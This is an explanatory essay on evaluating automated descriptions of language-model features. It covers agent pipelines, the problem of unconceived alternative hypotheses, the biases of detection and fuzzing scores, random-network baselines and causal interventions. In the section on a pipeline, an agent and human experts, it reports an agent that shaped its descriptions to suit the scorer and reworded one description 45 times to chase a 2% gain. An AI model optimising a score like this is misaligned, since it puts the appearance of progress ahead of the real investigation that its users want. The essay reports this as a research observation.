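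InterpAgent then orders the descriptions by their average rank across seven metrics, finds the metrics on which they score worst, and writes revisions to improve those scores. Each revision is supposed to differ from earlier attempts in meaning and structure. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the leading description stops changing and new controls reveal no counterexamples.

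In the first case study, the one-shot label for a feature mentioned knowledge and technology but not that the activating text was in French. This table gives shortened versions of the five candidate descriptions. Separation is the gap, in standard deviations, between the feature's average activation on texts that should activate it and on controls. The rating is a language model's judgment of how well each description captures the feature's top examples.

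| Candidate | Final place | Separation | Rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label: knowledge and understanding, especially of technology and troubleshooting | 5 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Revision 1: colloquial French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting | 2 | 2.24 | 6 |
| Revision 2: informal French about technology, troubleshooting and online communication | 1 | 2.53 | 4 |
| Revision 3: informal, colloquial French about technology and troubleshooting | 4 | −0.72 | 4 |
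| Revision 4: informal, colloquial French about technology, with pragmatic usage | 3 | 1.39 | 4 |

The first revision contained a real discovery and the other three mostly reworded it, yet their results differ widely. The texts written for the third revision activated the feature *less* than its controls did, although that revision is almost the same in meaning as the winning one. The most likely reason is that the agent wrote new test texts for each description, and some were better than others. If so, the ranking of the four revisions is weak evidence about which wording is right.

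All five candidates mention technology. An obvious rival, "informal French on any subject", is missing from the set. A few casual French sentences about cooking would have helped to test it.

InterpAgent classified this feature as having one meaning. It flags a feature as having several meanings when two well-supported descriptions differ in meaning and each scores better than the other on at least one metric. If all the well-supported descriptions reword the same idea, it classifies the feature as having one meaning by default.

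The second case study did trigger it. "Coding snippets and equations" had an average rank of 2.29, and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" was close behind at 2.57. This useful disagreement came from two separate starting points, since the first explanation came from the part of InterpAgent that searches for interesting features and the second was the one-shot label. The revision loop produced neither. Its revisions described terms from pharmacology and geometry, and then added details about hyphenated words and Spanish word forms.

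The feature may well have several meanings, as InterpAgent reported. But we could see the same result if it had a single meaning that no candidate captured. For example, a feature for dense technical notation might activate on both code and medical papers, so the descriptions "code" and "medical papers" would each be partly right.

### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen raised this problem for inference to the best explanation in his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*. Comparing hypotheses shows only that one is better than the rivals we have thought of, and it may still be "the best of a bad lot". To conclude that it is probably true, we also need reason to believe that the truth is probably among the hypotheses we compared.

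The chance that the top-ranked hypothesis is right is the chance that the set contains the right hypothesis, multiplied by the chance that the ranking picks it when it is there. If these are 50% and 90%, the top-ranked hypothesis is right 45% of the time. Perfect ranking would raise this only to 50%, while a set that always contained the right hypothesis would raise it to 90%, if the ranking stayed as reliable.

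Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) offers historical evidence that scientists often have it. They have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their own evidence supported well and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, explained heredity by proposing that the body's tissues give off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. If past scientists regularly missed such alternatives, present ones probably do too.

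The run on head 9.9 looks like a small case of the same kind. We can tell that an alternative is missing only because people had already found it. For a feature nobody has studied, we would have only the agent's list.

### Would an agent think of the right hypothesis?

In *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993), Lipton replied to van Fraassen's objection, which accepts that scientists rank theories reliably but denies that they have any reason to think the truth is among the theories they rank. Lipton argued that these positions are inconsistent. Scientists rely on background theories when they rank, and they will rank badly unless those theories are mostly true. But they chose the background theories by the same method, so the truth must often have been among the earlier candidates. People who can rank reliably must therefore be fairly good at coming up with true theories.

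An agent's background knowledge is mostly what its language model learned in training, and that knowledge sometimes supplies good candidate hypotheses. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about a task in which a model tracks which object is in which box. Claude said it did not recognise the published circuit, but it often guessed a high-level account much like the published one without running any experiments.

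Head 9.9 is a harder case for Lipton. When asked directly, Claude could recite the Mary and John circuit from memory and correctly identified head 9.9 as a name mover, which copies the right name. Yet the five hypotheses in the published round left out the division of labour between the heads. An agent's relevant background knowledge therefore does not always appear in its hypotheses. Such knowledge is also likely to help most with behaviours that researchers have already documented, while agents would be more useful on undocumented ones.

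Another reason Lipton's argument is weaker here is that an agent can often rank two descriptions by checking which one better predicts 24 measured activations. This check takes little theory about networks, so ranking well is poor evidence that the agent will think of the right description.

Jonah Schupbach's *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?* (2014) argues that inference to the best explanation is not meant to supply good candidate explanations. Any form of inference can go wrong if we start from bad material, and we do not reject deductive logic because people sometimes reason from false premises.

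This distinction helps anyone debugging an agent, because new ranking criteria will not repair a poor list of hypotheses. It does not help someone decide whether to believe the agent's report, because the conclusion about head 9.9 is a claim about what the head does, not merely about which of several guesses did best.

Finnur Dellsén makes a similar criticism in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* (2017), arguing that neither Lipton nor Schupbach removes the original problem. We may still have no reason to think any available hypothesis is true, whichever part of the reasoning we blame. Dellsén recommends that defenders of inference to the best explanation revise the rule instead.

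In another 2017 paper, *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Dellsén suggests that searching for rivals and finding none could justify confidence in a set of candidates. The result is evidence that there are no rivals, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find one if one existed. A long search by many scientists with different ideas is stronger evidence than a brief search by a few who think alike.

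We can judge an agent's search partly by how independent its attempts are. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a better description exists, and each independent attempt would have a 30% chance of finding it. After ten independent failures, the chance that one exists falls to about 3%. If the ten attempts all reword one idea, they count for little more than one attempt, and the chance falls only to about 41%. InterpAgent's four revisions of the French label are closer to rewordings than to independent attempts.

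### Improving the set and knowing when to reject it

One remedy is to make the candidates more diverse. Varying the evidence behind each candidate should work better than just asking for diversity, which InterpAgent already did and which was not enough. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) varies the evidence for neurons in image models. It crops a neuron's top images to the regions that activate the neuron most, sorts the crops into clusters and writes a separate hypothesis for each cluster. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars should then get a candidate for each. The method could split one meaning into several hypotheses, and it can't find a meaning that is absent from the top images.

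An agent could also remove one condition at a time from its leading description and add each result to the set of candidates. In the French example, removing the technology condition would have produced "informal French". The extra candidates would be cheap, since InterpAgent's whole process cost about $0.006 per feature with the small model GPT-4o mini.

Diverse candidates also lead to better tests. When Rott Shaham and colleagues compared methods of describing neurons, they pooled test images based on all the competing descriptions. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and dogs, but one description mentions only trains. That description may pass a test that uses only images based on it. The pooled test may also include a picture of a dog as an image that, under this description, shouldn't activate the neuron strongly. The neuron's strong activation will then reveal the mistake.

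The set should also include a null candidate, such as "no single description fits", and the agent must be free to choose it. Suppose we reserve 30% of the prior in the "so far" example for the possibility that neither description is right. The remaining 70% splits nine to one as before, giving the short description 63% and the longer one 7%. Suppose also that the feature would have a 30% chance of activating on "to date" if neither description were right. After it does activate, the probabilities are:

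- 18% for the short description
- 32% for the longer one
- 51% for neither

The longer description still beats the short one by 16 to 9. But it is now more likely to be wrong than right, and the best-supported answer is that neither description is right.

The weak point in this calculation is the 30% chance of activation, which is a guess. "Neither" makes no definite prediction because it does not say what the feature does. The same difficulty arises in Lipton's 1993 paper, which points out that either a hypothesis or its negation must be true. This is correct, but a bare negation is hard to test.

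A designer could get around this with a predictor that uses no description, such as one that compares each new text with stored examples of the feature's activations. If it did much better than every written description, the feature would have a pattern that none of the descriptions captured. If nothing predicted the feature well, the feature itself might be the problem. InterpAgent's flag for several meanings cannot show that all the descriptions are poor, because it requires at least two well-supported ones.

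The top-ranked hypothesis may still be wrong, so a ranking needs an absolute threshold as well. Lipton's condition that the best explanation be "sufficiently good" serves the same purpose. The French description ranked first with a rating of only 4 out of 10. InterpAgent has absolute targets, by default 80% accuracy on its tests and 85% confidence, but it uses them to decide when to stop. If it runs out of rounds first, it still returns a description, along with its scores. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) also revises its hypotheses until they pass every criterion or refinement stops, and returns the best-supported set either way. Both systems could instead report that they found no adequate description, which would require no new experiments.

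The threshold needs to apply to a demanding test. All four French revisions got a perfect score when a language model used them to tell activating texts from others, but that test used only five texts of each kind. Even a demanding test will not reject a wrong description that predicts the same results as the right one. The agent's account of head 9.9 could pass any threshold based on ordinary sentences, because the S-inhibition heads almost always steer attention to the right name. To find the mistake, the agent would have needed a candidate in which another head does the steering, and a way to intervene on that head.

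## Scoring a description by how well it predicts activations

A good description of a feature should let someone who has never seen the feature's activations predict where it will activate. A predictive score measures how well a language model judge can do this from the description alone. It is the most common way to rank descriptions, and often the only one used.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

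OpenAI's 2023 project used a score called simulation. The judge reads the description and a text, then predicts how strongly the neuron activates on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions are useless. Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge has to produce a number for every token.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced cheaper scores that only require the judge to answer yes or no. In detection, the judge reads the description and several short texts, and says which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge says whether those tokens activate the feature. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs about $600 by detection, $700 by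 fuzzing, and $3,600 to $18,700 by simulation.

The same description can do well on one score and badly on another. One description was, roughly, that a feature activates on linking verbs in formal prose. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the judge could recognise a marked "is" as the right sort of word. It scored only 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because it was too vague about which sentences qualify.

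Researchers often summarise yes-or-no answers with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of activating examples that the judge labels "yes".

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test has five activating examples and five silent ones. The judge correctly identifies four of the activating examples and wrongly labels one silent example as activating. Precision and recall are both 4/5, so F1 is also 0.8.

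### What a balanced test hides

In ordinary text, features are inactive far more than half the time. Paulo and colleagues report that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their data. Suppose a feature activates on one token in 1,000, and the judge still flags 80% of the tokens where the feature activates and 20% of those where it doesn't. In a million tokens, the judge will correctly flag 800 and wrongly flag 199,800, so only about 0.4% of its flags will be correct. F1 falls from 0.8 to less than 0.01, although neither the description nor the judge has changed.

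Researchers usually balance their tests anyway, because a small natural sample would contain almost no activations. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses four active and four inactive texts per feature, *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses 50 activating and 50 random ones, and Paulo and colleagues use 100 of each. Even 100 inactive examples are too few to measure the false-alarm rates that matter. A description with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 37% chance of producing no false alarms on 100 inactive examples. If it had 80% recall on our rare feature, only about 7% of its positive predictions would be right.

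*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports F1 instead of accuracy because of this imbalance. A judge that always answered "silent" would be 99.9% accurate on the feature above, but its recall would be zero. However, F1 reveals the false alarms only if the test keeps roughly the natural proportions of active and silent examples.

Using random texts that don't activate the feature also makes the test too easy. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the pipeline will probably describe the feature as "Tom" and give that description a perfect score. More varied data may not help, because a small random sample of non-activating texts is unlikely to contain any other "Tom". In an informal check, the same project used language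 models to turn descriptions into search patterns. About half the patterns matched their features' activations almost perfectly, while the others matched too much text, to varying degrees.

Scoring by recall alone favours descriptions that are too broad, and scoring by precision alone favours descriptions that are too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that activates on pictures of pets. The description "animal" gets perfect recall because every activating picture shows an animal, while "dog" gets perfect precision because every picture of a dog activates the neuron.

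They turned this into two tests of the metrics themselves. Each starts from labels that mark which inputs contain the right concept. The missing labels test deletes half of these labels at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random labels until there are twice as many, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases, though doing so doesn't prove that a metric is good. Only five of the 18 metrics they tried passed both tests reliably, including F1 and ordinary correlation.

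Correlation passed when the test inputs were a random sample. When half of them came from the neuron's strongest activations, correlation failed the extra labels test because the score fell for only 60% of neurons instead of more than 99%. The OpenAI project had used this kind of sample. A test dominated by strong activations mostly measures recall, and Oikarinen and colleagues say this is why the project's high-scoring descriptions did badly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, which also counted texts that fitted a description but did not activate the neuron.

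Balanced tests raise the scores of broad descriptions more than those of exact ones, so the wrong candidate can rank first.

### A pipeline, an agent and human experts

In autumn 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sources of descriptions. They began with Delphi, a software library from Paulo and colleagues, and manually checked its labels for 50 features of the small language model Gemma 2 2B. They wanted each label to be brief, cover most of the feature's activations, stay accurate in edge cases, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect the feature had on the model's output.

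By these standards, 19 of the 50 labels failed. Seven didn't capture the range of inputs well enough, and seven described the inputs of features that are better described by their effect on the output. Two were wrong, including "short substrings" for a feature that activates on tokens ending in "u". Three were unclear or too long, including an 89-word list of days and times that 14 words could have replaced.

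They then built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write texts that should or shouldn't activate a feature, look for counterexamples to its own hypothesis, examine weak activations, and amplify a feature to see how the output changed. Human interpretability researchers also wrote descriptions, using similar tools. The table gives the average scores, in per cent, on the 27 features that had all three kinds of description. The embedding score measures whether texts that activate the feature are closer in meaning to the description than texts that don't, based on lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each.

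| Source of description | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |

(Parkhamchuk and Payne's own summary sets the experts' 58% on detection against the overall averages of the other two, which exaggerates the gap.)

The difference between Delphi and the agent is too small to mean much. Each came first on 13 of the 27 features. Scores for individual features are also very noisy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeated the scoring with different random draws of activating examples, and the ten features that scored highest on detection in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores were much steadier, but with 27 features, a 2.2-point gap between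 averages could still be luck.

The experts' deficit is too large to dismiss in this way. Parkhamchuk and Payne partly blame the scorer, arguing that the qualifications in careful descriptions confuse the judge. Their best example is the real feature behind the "so far" case. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's description, which added "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word of each phrase activates the feature, scored 59%.

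The likeliest explanation for that score is that the judge misapplied the expert's longer description. Delphi's result suggests that nearly all the activating texts contained "so far", which the expert's description also covers. Even if the expert was wrong about the other two phrases, this should have lowered the score very little, because few random texts contain them. A competent judge would therefore have given almost the same answers with either description. The embedding scores fit this explanation, since they don't require a judge to follow a description's conditions and the experts did nearly as well on them as the automated methods. But embeddings mostly compare subject matter, so a description with the right topic and the wrong details could also score well.

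The experts did less well on other features. One description, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored only 30.5% on detection. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that it was accurate in manual testing, but a check by people who didn't know where each description came from would be more convincing. Paulo and colleagues found that human descriptions scored about as well as those from language models, so the scorer does not generally give human descriptions lower scores. The experts in the later study may have done worse because they were writing for five criteria, most of which the scorer doesn't measure. One of them described what a feature predicts about the next token and scored 55%, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the inputs. The test only measured how well each description predicted activations, so it could not show whether the expert was right.

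Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that the features themselves limit the scores, since many may have no clean one-sentence description. The best score from any method averaged 91.6% for the five features whose activations were most concentrated on a single token, and 76.7% for the five most diffuse. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* offers the more hopeful hypothesis that some features only seem uninterpretable because researchers ask for an explanation in one attempt. However, the agent here did no better on average despite having many attempts.

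Unclear features might explain why everyone struggled, but not why the experts came last. The 84% score wasn't a firm ceiling either, since Parkhamchuk and Payne report that a simple script, which tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring result, beat both Delphi and the agent. The judge's errors look like the best explanation for why the experts fell so far behind, but the averages don't show how much of the gap those errors account for. A useful next experiment would have people or a stronger model apply the experts' descriptions to the same test texts. If the scores rose to Delphi's level, the descriptions were good and the judge's errors had lowered their scores.

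The scorer also affected how the agent behaved. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's, because those scored well. It rarely used the tool for amplifying features, which could have shown their effects on the output but did not improve its score. On one feature, it tested four theories in five rounds of experiments, then stopped investigating and reworded its description 45 times in a row to try to get a 2% improvement.

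### Scores from networks that have learned nothing

A description can predict activations well even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. As a control that should fail, they also fed a trained model random noise in place of its usual representation of each token. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, generated descriptions of them and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing.

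In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and the noise control scored close to chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in the smaller models.

One likely reason is that a random network still responds consistently to the same token, so an autoencoder can find a feature that activates on "bank" and a language model can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activations spread across tokens. In the random networks, most features activated on only one token or a few. In the trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. The descriptions of the random networks' features could therefore be accurate even though training had not produced those features.

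This has little effect on a ranking of rival descriptions of one feature, since they all describe the same network. But it means that a score of 0.8 can't show that a feature is part of anything the network learned to do, so an agent shouldn't use such a threshold to decide which features are important. However, the median fuzzing score did fall, from 0.76 to 0.55, when Paulo and colleagues left the autoencoder untrained instead of the language model.

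*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making comparisons with random networks routine. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found "responses" in its brain, because it ran a great many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The proposed safeguard is to apply the same interpretability method to B randomised copies of the network and calculate

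p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

A small p means random networks rarely do as well. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to read some property from a network's activations. Probes on the language model BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer, but at no layer were they statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 copies of the model with randomised weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain the information, because the test measures what training has added, and much of the information is already in the tokens and survives a pass through random weights.

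A feature in the trained network has no exact counterpart in a random one, so it is natural to compare the whole distributions of scores, as Heap and colleagues did. An agent could also report how widely a feature's activations are spread over different tokens, since this measure distinguished trained from random networks when the predictive scores did not.

### Fitting old examples and predicting new ones

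Philosophers distinguish between accommodation, in which someone builds a theory to fit facts they already know, and prediction, in which the theory comes first. In Lipton's example, scientists were only mildly impressed when Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table accounted for the sixty or so known elements, but much more impressed when others discovered elements he had predicted. This is puzzling, because a theory can entail an old fact just as firmly as a new one.

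Lipton gave two reasons why prediction might still deserve more credit. First, scientists can choose the most revealing predictions to test, but they have to accommodate whatever data they already have. Second, they can fudge a theory to fit a result they already know, perhaps without noticing. For a similar reason, medical trials hide from doctors which patients received the drug.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober made the second point more precise in a 2004 paper on overfitting. A complicated enough curve can pass through every point in a noisy dataset, but it will fit the noise as well as the pattern and predict new points badly. Successful prediction is indirect evidence that the theorist avoided overfitting. If we can inspect how someone built a theory and see that they balanced fit against complexity properly, accommodation need not be worse than prediction, and it may be better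 because it uses more data.

This gives a rule for when success on new examples should count for more. Delphi shows its language model 40 activating examples. If all of them contain "so far", the label "the phrase 'so far'" could hardly have been adjusted to fit them, so its fit is already decent evidence. A label that lists dozens of words and conditions could fit almost any 40 examples, so we need to test whether it predicts others. New examples also matter more when we can't tell how many drafts the model considered, or why it chose one.

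Many pipelines do use new examples. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the score from SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, in which a language model drafts a description from some examples and then predicts activations on a held-out set. This guards against fudging, but held-out texts from the same source can share its gaps. If every "Tom" in the collection follows "Hello", a thousand more texts from it will fit the descriptions "Tom" and "Tom after 'Hello'" equally well, so each text has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them. Testing a single sentence with "Tom" but no "Hello" would help distinguish the two.

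An agent that can experiment has a great advantage, because it can write such a sentence itself. But Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests built on generated inputs favour descriptions that are too narrow, because the generated examples of a concept never cover all of it. If an agent believes that a feature is about "so far", it may never test "to date". A ranking therefore needs both a sample of the feature's real activations, which can show what a description leaves out, and near misses written by the agent, which can show what it wrongly includes.

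The real activations should include weak ones, which Parkhamchuk and Payne say make up more than 98% of the total and look much noisier than the strongest. The description itself can also be written from examples across the whole range or from only the strongest, and neither is always better. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature for "buffer" and related words whose label scored 0.93 on detection when it was written from the whole range, and 0.74 when it was written from only the strongest examples. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest examples gave 0.89 and the whole range only 0.54. An agent could therefore write one description from each sample and test both on new texts.

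An agent that scores a draft on some texts, revises it and scores it again on the same texts is accommodating those texts, so they no longer count as new examples. This can easily mislead. If all 45 rewordings were equally good and luck moved each one's score by about one percentage point, the best would still beat the average by about two points, which is as much improvement as the agent was looking for. Fuzzing scores are especially risky here, because van der Ben and colleagues found them unreliable even when only the wording of a description changed.

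Choosing the best of several candidates also makes it harder to tell whether revision helps. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that one of InterpAgent's revised descriptions outranked the original label for about 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But InterpAgent made up to four revisions per feature. If it made all four and they were no better or worse than the original, one of them would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that figure, and GPT-4o mini's is well below it. A fairer test would let the agent pick its best revision, then compare that revision with the original on texts the agent had not used for any earlier score.

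## Testing a hypothesis by intervening on the network

A feature could activate whenever a certain word is coming without doing anything to produce it. Similarly, a low barometer reading predicts a storm, but moving the needle wouldn't start one, because falling air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Predictive scores can't show whether a feature affects the network's output, because they measure only what accompanies the feature's activations. To find out, an experimenter has to change the feature and see what happens to the output.

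The philosopher James Woodward built an account of causation on this idea in 2003. Roughly, X causes Y if, in the circumstances, some intervention on X would change Y. Much depends on what counts as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists Woodward's four conditions:

- The intervention alone sets the value of X, overriding whatever usually sets it.
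- It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
- It does not itself result from something that affects Y by another route.
- It leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from X to Y.

A drug trial breaks the second condition if patients recover because they expect the pill to work. Someone who checks the air pressure before deciding where to set a barometer's needle breaks the third, since the needle's position will still correlate with the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes observing a reading from setting it. P(storm | low reading) is high, but P(storm | do(low reading)) is the ordinary chance of a storm.

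Networks seem well suited to this kind of experiment because a program can overwrite one activation, leave the text and the weights alone, and run the rest of the computation as usual. But a hypothesis is rarely about a whole activation. For example, "This head carries the repeated name" is about one piece of information in the head's activation, and overwriting the activation also changes everything else the head carries. If some of that other information affects the output too, the experiment measures the effect of the head without isolating the effect of the repeated name.

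### Four kinds of intervention

Researchers mostly use four interventions on activations. All four leave the original text unchanged, and the components after the edited one recompute their activations.

| Intervention | What it changes | What it holds fixed | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | A component's activation, which becomes zero or an average | All other components, until the change reaches them | The output depends on this component |
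| Activation patching | A component's activation, which takes its value from a similar text | Whatever the two texts have in common | The component carries the information that differs between the texts |
| Interchange intervention | The part of an activation that supposedly stands for one step of a procedure | The parts that stand for other steps | This part plays that step's role in the procedure |
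| Steering | An activation, by adding a multiple of one direction | The rest of the activation | Pushing along this direction shifts the output |

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) uses subject-verb agreement to explain patching. A model should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". The experimenter runs the model on "The managers" and stores one head's activation, then runs it on "The manager" and records the difference between the scores it gives "is" and "are". The experimenter then runs "The manager" again, replacing the head's activation with the stored one. If the difference shifts towards "are", the head carries information about whether the subject is plural.

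An interchange intervention is the same operation as ordinary patching, but with a stricter test. The proposed procedure for the Mary and John task includes a step that identifies the repeated name. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain heads carry the result of that step. If the researcher is right, copying those heads' activations from a sentence in which Mary is the giver into one in which John is the giver should make the model answer "John". Any other change in the output would count against the hypothesis, whereas researchers using ordinary patching often check only whether the output changed.

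The replacement value also matters. Mueller notes that researchers generally consider it unprincipled to set an activation to zero unless zero is its default value. Zero is the default for sparse autoencoder features, which are inactive on most text, but not for most neurons and attention heads.

### Predicting an effect without intervening

Interventions take extra runs, but correlations can't in general predict their results. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why. Its simplest example has two activations that are always equal, and an output that depends only on the second. The first activation predicts the output perfectly, but steering it does nothing. More text would not reveal which activation the output depends on, because the two stay equal unless someone changes one of them.

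They also give a real example, which they selected after the fact. Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". One method ranks features by how their activations vary with the output. Ablating its top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised that probability to 40.3%.

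Guo and colleagues then compared two ways of predicting what happens when an experimenter ablates a single feature. The first fits a straight line to past activations and outputs. The second uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if each activation changed slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the planned edit, and averaging over prompts, gives an estimate of the effect:

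estimated effect = average of (edit × gradient)

Across four models, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of the ablations that had any effect, while the fitted line did so in only 17–35%. The second range overstates how misleading correlation was. The fitted line read only the last token, so it predicted no change for any feature that was inactive there, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong.

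This takes little compute, since one backward pass per prompt gives the gradient for every feature. An agent could estimate the effects of thousands of features and intervene only on the few that look important. The estimate is only reliable for modest changes. When Guo and colleagues steered features at five times their maximum observed activation, the real effect of most of them differed from the estimate by more than half.

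### Separate scores for inputs and outputs

DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), the agent in *From Input to Output*, tests activation claims and effect claims separately. For each sparse autoencoder feature, it writes an input hypothesis about what activates the feature, an output hypothesis about which tokens the feature promotes, and a functional hypothesis about how the two are connected. For example, if a feature activates on words about cats and promotes "cute" and "lovely", the functional hypothesis would be that mentions of cats push the model towards affectionate language.

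To score an input hypothesis, a language model writes texts that should activate the feature and similar texts that should not. Coverage is the share of the first group that activates it, and boundary rejection is the share of the second group that doesn't. The input score is their harmonic mean:

input score = 2 × coverage × boundary rejection / (coverage + boundary rejection)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A description with perfect coverage that rejects only half the near misses scores 0.67, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.75. A description needs at least 0.8 on both numbers to pass.

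DAFI computes the output score by intervening on the network. It amplifies the feature in texts that already activate it and records the change in each token's logit, the number a model assigns to a token before converting these numbers to probabilities. It keeps the 30 tokens whose logits rise most and the 30 whose logits fall most, and a language model judges which of them fit the hypothesis.

output score = (rises that fit − falls that fit) / total rises

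Suppose "cute" rises by 3 points, "lovely" by 2 and an unrelated token by 1, while "fierce" falls by 1.5. The hypothesis "affectionate words" fits tokens that account for 5 of the 6 points gained, so it scores 0.83. "Adjectives for animals" fits the same rising tokens but also fits "fierce", so the 1.5-point fall is subtracted and it scores 0.58. An early version of the score didn't subtract falls, and a hypothesis broad enough to fit every token could score very well. The pass mark is 0.5. For the functional hypothesis, a judge gives a rating from 1 to 5, and 4 is a pass.

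DAFI had up to ten rounds to improve its hypotheses about 250 features of Gemma 2 2B. The share of features that passed all three tests rose from 8% with its first hypotheses to 80%. On 100 of these features, DAFI's input score was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, an agent that refines only input descriptions. DAFI's output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for Token Change, a method that describes the tokens whose probabilities change when someone amplifies a feature.

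DAFI leads partly because it revised its hypotheses in response to the same scores used to compare the methods. Token Change gets no such feedback, and it used about 4,800 tokens of language-model text per feature, compared with DAFI's 758,000. SAGE used slightly more than DAFI, so the 13-point gap between them on inputs is the fairer comparison, although SAGE didn't revise its hypotheses in response to those scores either.

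Of the 215 features whose input and output hypotheses both passed, 70.7% had two hypotheses with different meanings. One feature activates on mentions of tourism and promotes the names of destinations, such as "Malibu" and "Puglia". Another activates on the word "alone" and promotes "horrible" and "cruel", so a description of its input would be a poor guide to what it does.

How poor the match is depends on how strictly one judges it. Tourism and tourist destinations are different concepts, but someone who read "tourism" would have roughly the right idea about the output. Most of the 70.7% are related pairs like this, and only about 7% of the features had no supported connection. One of those activates on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". A language model assigned the categories and the researchers reviewed them, but when two researchers categorised 40 features independently,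 they agreed on just 70%. The safest reading is that input descriptions usually identify the general area of a feature's effect but often miss the specific effect.

### Can reading activations replace an experiment?

An experimenter can also change the prompt instead of the network's internals. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a pipeline called CHIVE that does this for behaviours nobody planted in the model. It samples 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. An investigator model picks out unexpected behaviour, then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs in new responses.

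In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a script with a function called randomNum(max, min), and in 26 of 30 responses it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of tracing the calculation.

Karvonen and colleagues used the results to test whether reading a model's activations helps predict the outcomes of such experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 received a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. In some runs it could also call one of three tools up to five times. The tools were a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), and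 a natural-language autoencoder (which writes a description of an activation).

None of the tools helped on either of the two models tested. For the 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, Karvonen and colleagues scored how well the predictions separated true claims from false ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Varying the number of tool calls and token positions never moved the score by more than 0.012 from its value without tools. They excluded tools that intervene on the network, because such tools could come close to running the experiment being predicted.

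The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but not the connection between them. For edits that did affect the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included a statement that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. The predictor had to guess at causes from ideas that appeared near each other, often in thousands of tokens of text, and misleading hints offset the good ones.

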